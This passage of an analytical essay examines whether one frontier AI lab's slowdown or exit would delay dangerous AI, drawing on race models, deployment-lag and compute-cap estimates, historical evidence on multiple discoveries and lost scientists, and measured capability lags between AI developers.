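If a common rule makes all three labs wait, none of them loses ground and they get the full reduction in hazard. The industry should accept another month whenever V is at least r, which is 0.25 per cent. The threshold for a lab acting alone is 33 times as high, so there are many delays that each lab would refuse alone but would want if all three waited.

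In the calibrated model, the best common rule for the labs cuts capability research to 0.06 per cent of computing power. Takeoff then lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 6 per cent. If the rule can lengthen takeoff by at most 12 months, the probability falls only to 47 per cent.

### What happens when one lab slows down alone

Gan then fixes one lab's research share and lets the other two choose their best response. Gan compares this case with a rule that holds all three labs to the same share.

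| Research share of the lab that slows | Research share of each rival | Probability of catastrophe if one lab slows | Probability if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When one lab almost stops its capability research, its rivals slow down too, from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, which is 27 per cent of the reduction under the common rule.

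Most of this reduction comes from the restrained lab itself. If the rivals had stayed at 50 per cent, the probability would still have fallen to about 61 per cent, because the restrained lab would have contributed almost none of its third of the hazard. The rivals' response accounts for only about four points of the reduction. The result therefore relies heavily on the assumption that each lab contributes a separate share of the danger. If the danger came mainly from the first very capable system, whoever built it, one lab's restraint would help only by delaying that system.

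Under Gan's formula for arrival dates, rivals that spend 35 per cent on research finish in about 20 months, so one lab's near-total restraint delays the first arrival by only about two months. That lab falls four years behind, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 per cent.

Rivals may also speed up. Let Π be the size of the prize and B the value that each surviving lab has whether or not it wins. When one lab slows slightly, the others slow too if

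Π/B > N(N−2)

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. Two things happen when a competitor drops back. The contest among the remaining labs becomes closer, so a head start moves each lab's odds by more, which encourages speed. But each lab now expects to win more often and so has more to lose from a catastrophe, which encourages caution. The second effect dominates if the prize is large compared with B.

With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. For rivals to slow down, the prize must be more than three times B with three labs, eight times with four, and fifteen times with five. One lab's restraint is therefore more likely to make the others speed up when there are more labs. Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize of exactly three times B, so a slight slowdown by one lab produces no response. A large slowdown makes the rivals slow down too, as the table shows.

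A lab that leaves the industry could have a much larger effect than one that stays and stops research, depending on how the model divides the hazard among labs. In Gan's main version, each of the two remaining labs would be responsible for half of the hazard instead of a third. They would therefore give it more weight and cut research to 11 per cent, and takeoff would last almost 28 months. In an alternative version, each lab keeps its original third. The remaining labs would then choose about 35 per cent and finish in about 20 months, as they do when their rival stays but stops research. Losing a lab thus delays takeoff by about ten months in the main version and two in the alternative, and no data on AI companies show which version is right.

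The other inputs are illustrative too. The 75 per cent probability and the 18-month takeoff come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing labs spend 50 per cent on research and chose κ to reproduce that figure, so the 8.3 per cent threshold does not measure how real companies value a month. The size of the prize, half of the industry's value, is also an assumption. With the same κ, racing labs spend only 8 per cent on research if the prize is a quarter of the industry's value, and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, if it is three-quarters.

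The assumed probability of catastrophe matters just as much. If it is 25 per cent at full speed, the threshold for accepting a month's delay falls to 1.7 per cent, and a common rule would reduce the probability by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If it is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ can reproduce the assumed research share, because impatience and the labs' disregard for the risk they impose on one another would already push that share past 50 per cent. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a 5 to 10 per cent probability of catastrophe, though the surveys did not ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

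The relative importance of the forces driving the race also depends on the danger. In the baseline, making the prize independent of speed would close 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If each lab first took full account of the hazard it creates, the same change would close only 39 per cent of the gap. The average over the two orders, which is a Shapley value, is 65 per cent. This average falls to 44 per cent when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent.

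Better safety work can also lead labs to do more capability research. In the model, if all three labs raised their safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, they would also raise their capability research to 75 per cent. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also set their pace. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. In the model, such an agreement can reduce risk but gives no lab a reason to slow down.

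If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance everyone's models and add to everyone's danger. The labs would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can read them too. The result still shows that spillover can weaken the motive to race even while it helps followers catch up.

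### When labs can watch one another

Labs in Gan's model choose a pace and keep to it, whereas real companies can see some of what their rivals do and adjust their own pace. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study when such a conditional willingness would be enough. In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each month of development raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would end both businesses. Only further development creates this risk, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

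If the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm continues whatever the other does. If the risk is high enough, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too. The threshold is the point where the risk from a little more development equals the percentage by which that development would raise the firm's profits, assuming its rival has stopped. For example, if another month would raise all future profits by 3 per cent and carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster, a firm continues. At a 4 per cent risk, it would prefer to stop.

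When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past this point. Suppose firm A stops there. Firm B no longer has to worry that A will overtake it, and the risk of going on alone exceeds the gain, so B stops as well. A can foresee this, so it can safely stop first. The same reasoning extends to more than two firms. Competing firms still develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and possibly further, but only up to a limit.

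In this case, one lab's restraint has a large effect because its rival responds. The effect depends on the rival being able to verify that the lab has stopped, and on each lab knowing that the other is rational. If each learns slowly enough what the other has done, both may race until disaster strikes. With faster but imperfect monitoring, they eventually stop, but each prefers to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, and the technology advances further while they wait.

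Trust matters in a similar way, because each firm may suspect that its rival is the kind of firm that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster in every equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither firm gains by deviating alone). At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Greater transparency can do harm at intermediate levels of trust, because it makes waiting for the other firm to stop more attractive than stopping first. It helps again once detection is fast enough.

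The permanent stop is a strong assumption. It rules out Geoffrey Irving's proposal that one lab should stop publicly and resume if nobody follows. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published two months later, models firms that can slow down, pause and resume at any time, so it allows for his proposal.

Here safety research advances at a fixed speed, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of it. A pause does not remove the risk at once, because a model that is already too capable stays dangerous until safety research catches up. The outcome depends on how high the risk is:

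| Risk of disaster | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Low | Race |
| Intermediate | Race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other |
| High | Pace themselves |

These results concern strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. Under pacing, a firm that is behind keeps racing, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. When the firms are level and not too far ahead of safety research, both pause. So a leader that sees its rival rushing to catch up can't conclude that the rival would never slow down, because the rival may intend to stop when it draws level.

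In the intermediate range, the same firms with the same profits and risks could end up either racing or pacing, and the model does not determine which. This formalizes Vitalik Buterin's complaint that predictions of a race come true partly because labs act on them. A public pause might change what rivals expect, but it is less likely to slow them down in the low-risk range, where a rival would take advantage of the pause whatever it had expected.

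Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, the risk is greater and firms are more patient, but secrecy makes it harder. A firm that can develop a model for some time before its rival finds out can build a larger lead before the rival responds, which makes cheating on a tacit agreement more attractive. The value of a pause therefore depends on whether outsiders can see a lab's internal models, which may be well ahead of its public ones. A lab that stops releasing products but continues research in private gives its rivals little reason to follow.

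Except in Gan's case of complete publication, all these models assume that a lab's progress depends only on its own effort. A follower can't learn from the leader's papers or train on its outputs, so a pause by the leader doesn't directly slow the follower. Including such learning would raise the influence of a leading lab and lower that of a lab from which nobody learns.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes another argument for restraint, this one about governments. It represents the opposing view, that a country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), as a prisoner's dilemma. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. If neither country races, each gets 3 units of value. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In this model, a country is better off racing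 whatever its opponent does, though both countries do better if neither races than if both do.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race. But they think this certainty is implausible, because a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race, while cooperation and carefully designed deterrence make that less likely. The dilemma leaves out this influence by treating the opponent's decision as fixed.

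The amount of influence a country needs for restraint to be the better choice depends on the payoffs. Suppose the opponent will certainly race if the country does. Racing is then worth 2 units, and restraint is worth 3 multiplied by the chance that the opponent also holds back, so restraint is better only if that chance is above two-thirds. If a mutual race is more dangerous than its supporters think and is worth only 1 unit, a chance above one-third is enough. The numbers are arbitrary, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn, but the calculation shows why their argument about the dangers of racing supports their argument about influence. A country can be less confident that its opponent will also hold back, and still do better by showing restraint, if a mutual race is more dangerous.

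### What a pause or waiting period delays

A lab can slow down in ways that barely affect its research. In the simple race above, a complete six-week stop by one of three identical labs would cause a delay of about two weeks. By contrast, Lifland estimated a delay of two to three days from Anthropic's postponement of a single training run.

A waiting period limits which models a lab can use in its research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the forum users elifland and romeo (2026) call the general form a deployment lag. Under a two-month lag, researchers can continue their work, but with slightly worse AI assistants, which must be at least two months old or no more capable than the lab's models were two months earlier.

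The lag slows research more when the assistants are improving faster. If AI assistance doubles the speed of research every four months, a lab using two-month-old assistants works at about 71 per cent of the speed it could otherwise reach. If assistance doubles the speed every month, the same lag reduces this to 25 per cent. A fixed waiting period therefore has a stronger effect late in takeoff, when progress is fastest. The loss also builds up, because each generation of models helps to build the next.

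This fits the AI Futures Project's simulations, in which the 14-day wait delays the full automation of AI research, and delays the later automation of nearly all white-collar work by about twice as long. Lifland also estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei has proposed as a legal requirement, would delay the automation of AI research by a median of about two months and that of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are highly uncertain.

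Lifland calls the assumptions behind the longer wait generous. The wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The delay would be shorter if a company could use a series of small improvements without waiting.

The estimates for a waiting period seem to describe a world in which whoever leads observes the wait, or in which the leader is too far ahead to lose the lead through a short delay, so they don't directly measure how replaceable Anthropic is. The 14-day wait is a promise by one company, while the 60- to 90-day wait would bind every frontier company in the United States. If the simulation of the 14-day wait had let unrestricted rivals take the lead, each day of waiting should have had much less effect than under the general rule, but the effect per day is about the same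 or slightly greater. Gould and Bostock's estimates likewise work out at 2.6 days of delay for each day of a 14-day wait and 2.1 for each day of a 60-day wait.

They therefore measure how much a waiting period slows the developers that comply with it. If the nearest unrestricted rival's pace doesn't change, one company's wait can delay the first arrival by no more than its lead over that rival, as with labs A and B earlier. A rule that also binds the rival removes that limit.

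Limits on computing power could produce longer delays. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, an independent auditor check the figures, and a rule limit the share used for capability research. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64 to 19 per cent and uses most of the freed computing power to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

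Gan's model gives a shorter delay for a similar rule. Holding all three labs to 15 per cent would lengthen takeoff from 18 to about 25 months, a delay of about seven months, by the same formula for arrival dates. The two delays need not match because the starting points differ, but both are several times the two-month delay that Gan's model gives when only one lab almost stops its capability research.

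## Simultaneous discoveries and the loss of individual scientists and leaders

Models of an AI race generally assume that if one lab stops, another can make the same breakthrough. The history of science offers some evidence on how realistic this is. If several people often make the same discovery independently, losing one of them should delay the discovery only slightly. Economists have also studied what happened when a research field, a university or a country suddenly lost someone important.

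### The argument from multiple discoveries

Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace each worked out natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone at almost the same time. Sociologists call such cases multiples, and call a discovery that only one person made a singleton. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples under the title *Are Inventions Inevitable?* People usually infer from multiples that once existing knowledge comes close enough to an idea, several people are likely to have it. On this view, Matt Clancy writes in *How common is independent discovery?*, someone else would have come up with relativity if Einstein had died in childhood.

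The sociologist Robert Merton (1961) went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*. He assembled 264 multiples and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so singletons need explaining. He argued that most singletons would have been multiples if other people working toward the same result had not stopped once they saw it in print. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, one of Merton's arguments was that scientists care intensely about being first, which would make little sense if nobody else was close behind.

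That argument is weaker than it looks, because people who are racing can sincerely believe that a competitor is about to overtake them and usually be wrong. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) reports a survey of 822 structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. On average, they estimated a 27 per cent chance that a rival would beat them between submitting a paper and publishing it. The real figure was about 3 per cent.

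Merton had better evidence in the case of Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts Merton's point that these discoveries were unknown after Cavendish's death, yet other scientists made them again. This is close to an ideal experiment, because Cavendish's silence withheld his results without discouraging others from working on the same problems. But it shows only that others eventually made the same discoveries. A discovery repeated after 50 years still counts as a multiple, even though its first discoverer had a timing effect of 50 years.

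### How many multiples chance would produce

The psychologist Dean Simonton instead explains multiples by treating chance as the primary cause of scientific creativity. In his account, ideas combine largely at random, and logic, genius and the zeitgeist (the intellectual climate of the time) help or hinder the process. In the late 1970s he examined multiples using the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability that a rare event will occur a given number of times if each occurrence is independent of the others.

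Suppose that many researchers each have a small chance of hitting on a certain idea, and that on average μ of them succeed. The probability that exactly k people find it is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

| Average number of discoverers per idea (μ) | Ideas that nobody finds | Share of discoveries that are multiples | Chance that a given discoverer had a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 3% | 6% |
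| 0.5 | 61% | 23% | 39% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% | 63% |
| 2 | 14% | 69% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 97% | 99% |

With an average of one discoverer per idea, 42 per cent of discoveries are multiples, enough to fill a long list, yet more than a third of the available ideas go undiscovered. Multiples can therefore be common even when no particular discovery was inevitable.

The last column matters for replaceability because it gives the probability that a discoverer has a backup, meaning at least one other person who would have found the same idea. The researchers are independent, so one person's success doesn't alter anyone else's chances, and the probability of a backup is 1 − e^(−μ). This is higher than the share of discoveries that are multiples because each multiple has at least two discoverers. At μ = 1, a discoverer has a backup 63 per cent of the time.

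Chance can produce multiples at any value of μ, so any conclusion drawn from them depends on that value. To estimate it, researchers need data on singletons as well.

### What the lists leave out

Lists like Ogburn and Thomas's include only discoveries that at least two people made independently. The compilers did not sample all discoveries and check how many had a second discoverer, so their lists show that multiples happen, as Clancy points out, but not how common they are. The lists also lean towards famous discoveries, whose history scholars have studied closely enough to find a second discoverer.

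Compilers also have to decide when two discoveries are the same. Critics harshly criticized the 1922 list for being imprecise about this, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. For example, Thomas Edison, Joseph Swan and Alexander Lodygin all have some claim to the light bulb, but their bulbs were not identical. All three were replaceable if the discovery is electric lighting, but perhaps none of them was if it is a particular bulb that lasted and that people could afford. The same choice arises with two AI systems that perform equally well but have different safeguards.

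Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, identifies simultaneous discoveries by how later papers cite them. If later authors keep citing the same two papers together inside one pair of brackets, they probably regard them as reporting the same idea. His algorithm found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The paired papers tend to have similar wording and to appear close together in time, often back to back in the same issue of a journal. The method can't show how common simultaneous discoveries are, because both papers need at least five citations and the algorithm needs the full text of at least three papers that cite them both. It also misses any case in which the second team abandoned its paper or nobody noticed that paper.

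### How often two teams finish together

Hill and Stein could also count the abandoned projects. A protein has a definite structure, so two teams studying the same protein are after the same answer. Journals require each team to upload its structure to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive hides the structure until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a second team uploaded the structure of the same or a very similar protein before it could see the first team's result. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or just under 5 per cent.

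In one case, a team at the University of California, Irvine, uploaded the structure of a complex of two proteins on March 27, 2013, and a team at Leiden University uploaded a structure of the same complex a week later. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. The Leiden team reported that the proteins fitted together in essentially the same way in both structures. Without the Irvine team, other scientists would have waited about two months longer for the structure.

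Clancy reviews several other attempts to measure the rate, and most of them point to a low one.

| Evidence | What counts as a multiple | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 academics in 1966 | Someone else publishes first during a project | 2.5% of projects |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Two papers introduce the same term in one year | 5.6% of lasting terms, probably an overestimate |
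| US patent disputes over who invented first, 1998–2014 | Two applicants claim the same invention | 0.02% of granted applications |

Clancy extrapolated the first figure from the survey, in which 1.2 per cent of academics said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. He doubled this percentage, assuming that the average project was half finished. The second figure is too high because the same author may have written both papers. The patent figure is extremely low, even though Clancy generously counts all 1,329 disputes as genuine double inventions.

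These rates measure near-ties, a much stricter test than whether someone else would have made the discovery later. Clancy tries to estimate the chance of later discovery from them by assuming that another team has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing an idea in any given year. On that assumption, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 0.98²⁰ (67 per cent) at the lower rate and 0.97²⁰ (54 per cent) at the higher, so more than half of abandoned ideas would still be undiscovered by then.

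The result depends on the period that the risk covers. Clancy's calculation spreads it over a year, but Hill and Stein's 3 per cent applies only to the months between submission and publication. If that gap averages four months and the risk stays constant, 20 years contain 60 such periods, and the chance that nobody else solves the protein is 0.97⁶⁰, or 16 per cent. This figure is probably too low, because teams that start when a new technique appears will tend to finish at around the same time, and the risk should fall once they have all finished. Still, a low rate of near-ties is compatible with the typical protein structure being either fairly replaceable or mostly irreplaceable over 20 years.

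### Obvious prizes and overlooked ideas

Averages also combine important discoveries with minor ones, which tend to attract fewer competing teams. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that several teams were racing to solve received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Clancy reports that in related work by the same economists, the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the chance of another team publishing is 10 per cent a year instead of 2 or 3, the chance that an idea remains undiscovered after 20 years falls to 12 per cent.

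Clancy concludes that losing individual scientists can change the details of science but not its main course. The exceptions are important ideas that did not look promising beforehand. Few people work on them, so if one researcher gives up, it may be a long time before another tries.

AI research resembles research on the popular proteins in that several well-funded labs are pursuing the same obvious goal. This evidence suggests that if one lab failed to develop a capability they all expect to be valuable, another probably would. Backups are less likely for an unfashionable method that later proves essential, or for a technique for making models safer that only a handful of people are looking for. A researcher who finds such a thing, or a funder who pays for the work when nobody else will, could greatly change when it is discovered, even in a field where most people have almost no effect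 on timing.

Competition for an obvious prize also affects the quality of the work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein model scientists who decide how long to work on a project, knowing that a rival may publish first. In the model, the most promising projects attract the most entrants, so scientists rush them most. The protein data fit this prediction: teams in the most competitive races uploaded their structures two months sooner than teams working on less sought-after proteins, and their work was significantly worse (Kellogg Insight, 2025). Stein (2021) adds that the pattern is weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first, which suggests that the rush itself lowers quality.

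So a rival that never wins can still have a character effect. Removing one team from a crowded race might hardly change the date of the discovery but give the others time to do the work properly. How much they slow down depends on how much they value second place, which the biologists also underestimated. They expected a paper that came second to receive 59 per cent fewer citations than the winner, but it received only 21 per cent fewer. If the heads of AI labs similarly overestimate how much they would lose by coming second, they will race harder than is in their own interest.

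Losing a race also changes what the loser does next. Some teams had run their experiments but not yet uploaded a structure when a rival published. They took 1.4 years longer to upload than teams beaten later in the process, and they used the time to add further structures and say more about what the protein does. Without the winner, these teams might have supplied the basic structure, but some of this extra work would not have been done.

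### When scientists can't see one another's work

Rival teams often do similar research because they read the same papers, but war has occasionally disrupted access to them. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger that used the wording of paper titles to measure how similar the two sides' research was. Before 1914, an American paper resembled its closest German counterparts about as much as its closest American ones. The resemblance to papers from Germany and its allies then declined steadily until the war ended.

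American and Soviet mathematicians were partly isolated from each other for much longer. Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow whose members, above all Vladimir Arnold, opened up subjects that Americans studied far less than one would expect given how many mathematicians America had. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. After the Cold War, he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

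This evidence concerns the direction of research more than the timing of discoveries. Isolated communities did not simply make the same discoveries in parallel. However, Clancy notes that the sudden arrival of Soviet mathematics had no obvious dramatic effect on the field's overall quality, perhaps because the most important results had already crossed the Iron Curtain or because both sides had found them.

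Simultaneous discoveries are evidence of replaceability only if the discoverers worked independently. When two AI labs announce similar results within weeks of each other, knowledge passing between them may make each lab look more replaceable than it is.

### When a star scientist dies

Sudden deaths let researchers observe the effect of a person's absence directly, because their timing is unrelated to how the person's field was faring. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They followed these stars' co-authors, a total of 5,267 star and co-author pairs, and compared them with similar co-authors of stars who had not died.

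After star scientists died, their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The decline was steeper for collaborators working on topics close to the star's own, and Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang conclude that the collaborators had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas. The loss of help on joint projects or of influence over grants seems to explain little of the decline. Recent and close collaborators fared only slightly worse than the rest, and collaborators of stars well connected at the National Institutes of Health, the main funder, fared no worse than others.

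The effect on the whole field also depends on whether other researchers entered it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for these newcomers using a larger sample of 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003, some of them after a long illness. They divided the stars' work into 3,076 narrow subfields with an algorithm that compares the content of papers and ignores who wrote or cited them. They then compared these with 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive.

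After a star scientist's death, papers by former collaborators in the subfield fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers before the death, so the rise fully offset the fall within five years. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

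Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere, and the growth came mainly from papers that did not build on the subfield's existing literature. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the top 1 per cent by citations increased by 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not increase.

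In the terms used for AI, these stars had little timing effect on the volume of research in their subfields but a considerable character effect on its content. The study counts papers, excluding the star's own, so it can't show whether particular discoveries were delayed. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so they did more work in the star's subfield by doing less elsewhere.

Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they saw little point in challenging the star scientists, not because the stars controlled money or journals. After a star died, fewer newcomers arrived where the star's collaborators held a large share of the funding or sat on the panels that awarded it, although some of these differences are statistically weak. If a dominant AI lab also discourages entrants, a list of its existing competitors understates how many there would be without it.

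Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin caution against applying their results to fields in which research needs expensive, specialised equipment, since the people who control access to it are likely to favour insiders. They tried to test this with subfields that rely heavily on large clinical trials and found effects of similar size, but had too few such subfields to be confident. They also leave open whether the findings hold for industrial research, where market signals influence which approaches people take. Frontier AI development is both industrial and extremely expensive. An outsider with a fresh idea can write a biology paper more easily than train a frontier model, so a leading lab's replacement would probably be an established rival with its own chips. The field's direction might therefore change less than in the life sciences.

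### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Some departments lost many people and others none, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared these losses with the damage that Allied bombing did to university buildings in the Second World War.

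When a department lost 10 per cent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of the normal spread between departments) and stayed lower in the long run. The loss of star scientists did the most harm. Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital reduced a department's output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect faded. Departments could rebuild their laboratories but did not find equally good scientists to replace those they had lost.

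Waldinger's earlier paper, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), covers physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities between 1925 and 1938. It finds that losing colleagues, even outstanding ones, had no effect on the scientists who stayed behind. A previous version of the same title reports two exceptions. The quality of the local faculty was very important for doctoral students, and professors' productivity depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked. This fits the American evidence that a star's death most hurt people who worked on the same subject.

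Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so the dismissals must have hurt German universities more than science as a whole. Similarly, when researchers leave an AI lab for a competitor, the lab loses more than the field does.

The comparison between people and buildings may not apply to AI at all. Physicists and chemists in the 1930s needed far less equipment than many scientists do now, and mathematicians needed almost none. Even a gifted AI researcher can't train a large model without computing power. A lab that lost a tenth of its chips could replace them, just as the universities rebuilt, but only if somebody would sell it more.

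### National leaders who died in office

Scientists influence others mostly through ideas, whereas the head of a company or a government decides what other people do. Economists have also used deaths to study leaders' influence. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) compares countries' economic growth before and after their national leaders died in office from natural causes or accidents.

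A leader's successor may be better or worse. If growth rises by two percentage points after one leader's death and falls by two after another's, the average change is zero, even though both leaders made a large difference. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed by more than usual in either direction. It did, most strongly in autocracies, where leaders face few constraints.

The result measures the difference between a leader and the successor, which is narrower than the leader's importance. Where parties and voters pick similar people, one death will change little even if the office is very powerful. A death can also disrupt a country for a while, whoever takes over. Growth is also only one of the things a leader affects.

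Replacing the head of an AI lab is likewise a smaller change than removing the lab. The company keeps its researchers, chips and customers, so the release date of its next model may barely change, but its policy on safeguards or on releasing model weights could change within weeks. A chief executive who can overrule the board and investors is closer to the leader of an autocracy.

But competition constrains chief executives more than it constrains most autocrats, because customers can switch to another model more easily than citizens can switch to another government. The constraint is tightest on decisions that rivals can exploit quickly, such as how fast to develop the next system. It is looser when a decision would do the company little harm, so a change of leader should make more difference to those decisions.

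## How long AI competitors take to catch up

In the example of labs A and B, B was four months behind A. Analysts have measured the gaps between real AI developers, and most of their recent estimates lie between a few weeks and seven months. If the leading company disappeared, the next one may take longer than the measured gap to reach the same point, because the followers in these measurements could see what the leader had done.

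### Measuring a lag

To decide when one model has caught up with another, analysts need a scale that covers both. No single benchmark (a standard set of test questions) works for long, because the best models get close to full marks on most benchmarks within one to three years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines more than 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scores from models tested on both an older benchmark and a newer, harder one link the two, so the scale can span several years. In Epoch's figures from May 2026, the original GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores 158.

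Epoch measured the lag of open-weight models for each day between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which no model of any kind had scored higher. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on November 18, 2025, with 153.5, so Kimi was about five months behind.

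That comparison does not account for uncertainty in the scores. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as matching an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average lag was four months by this lenient test, and six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher.

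Looking back measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. Analysts can also look forward and count the time from a leading model's release until a follower matches it. The two methods give different answers because leaders improve in jumps. Suppose the leader has scored 100 all year and releases a model that scores 110 on January 1. Its follower releases a model that scores 101 on February 1 and one that scores 110 on September 1. Looking back from February 1, the follower is one month behind, because the leader first passed 101 on January 1. Looking forward from January 1, the follower takes eight months to catch up.

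The Chinese company DeepSeek's model R1, released on January 20, 2025, shows the same difference. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) looked back from R1 and put it 130 days behind the frontier, the time since OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) looked forward from o1-preview and found that the first open-weight model to match it, an updated version of R1, came 8.5 months later. The two analyses also use different benchmarks, which may explain part of the difference between their estimates.

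The forward measure is more useful for questions about replaceability because it shows when the leader's capability became available from someone else. But nobody can calculate it until the follower has caught up, so it is of little use for the newest models.

Cloutier and colleagues think competitors are catching up faster. In the current period, when models work as agents on long tasks, open-weight models took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They conclude that the time to catch up has halved in each of three eras. Three eras are a small sample for a trend, and the result depends on which model they choose as the start of each. They also still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, although the open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher on their own tests.

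### How long leads last

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from its release on March 14, 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on February 29, 2024. Epoch counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

Leadership among companies has been more stable than this suggests. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 12, 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Epoch also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when it is within the margin of error. Cloutier and colleagues found that the average interval between frontier releases fell from 213 days in the early era to 51 days in the current one. More frequent releases shorten each model's time in the lead even if the companies are no closer to one another.

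The other published lags mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the trained parameters private.

| Date of estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability on the ECI since January 2023 | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability on the ECI since January 2026 | 4 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber tasks on a separate Epoch index | 6 to 7 months |
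| December 3, 2026 | General capability on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

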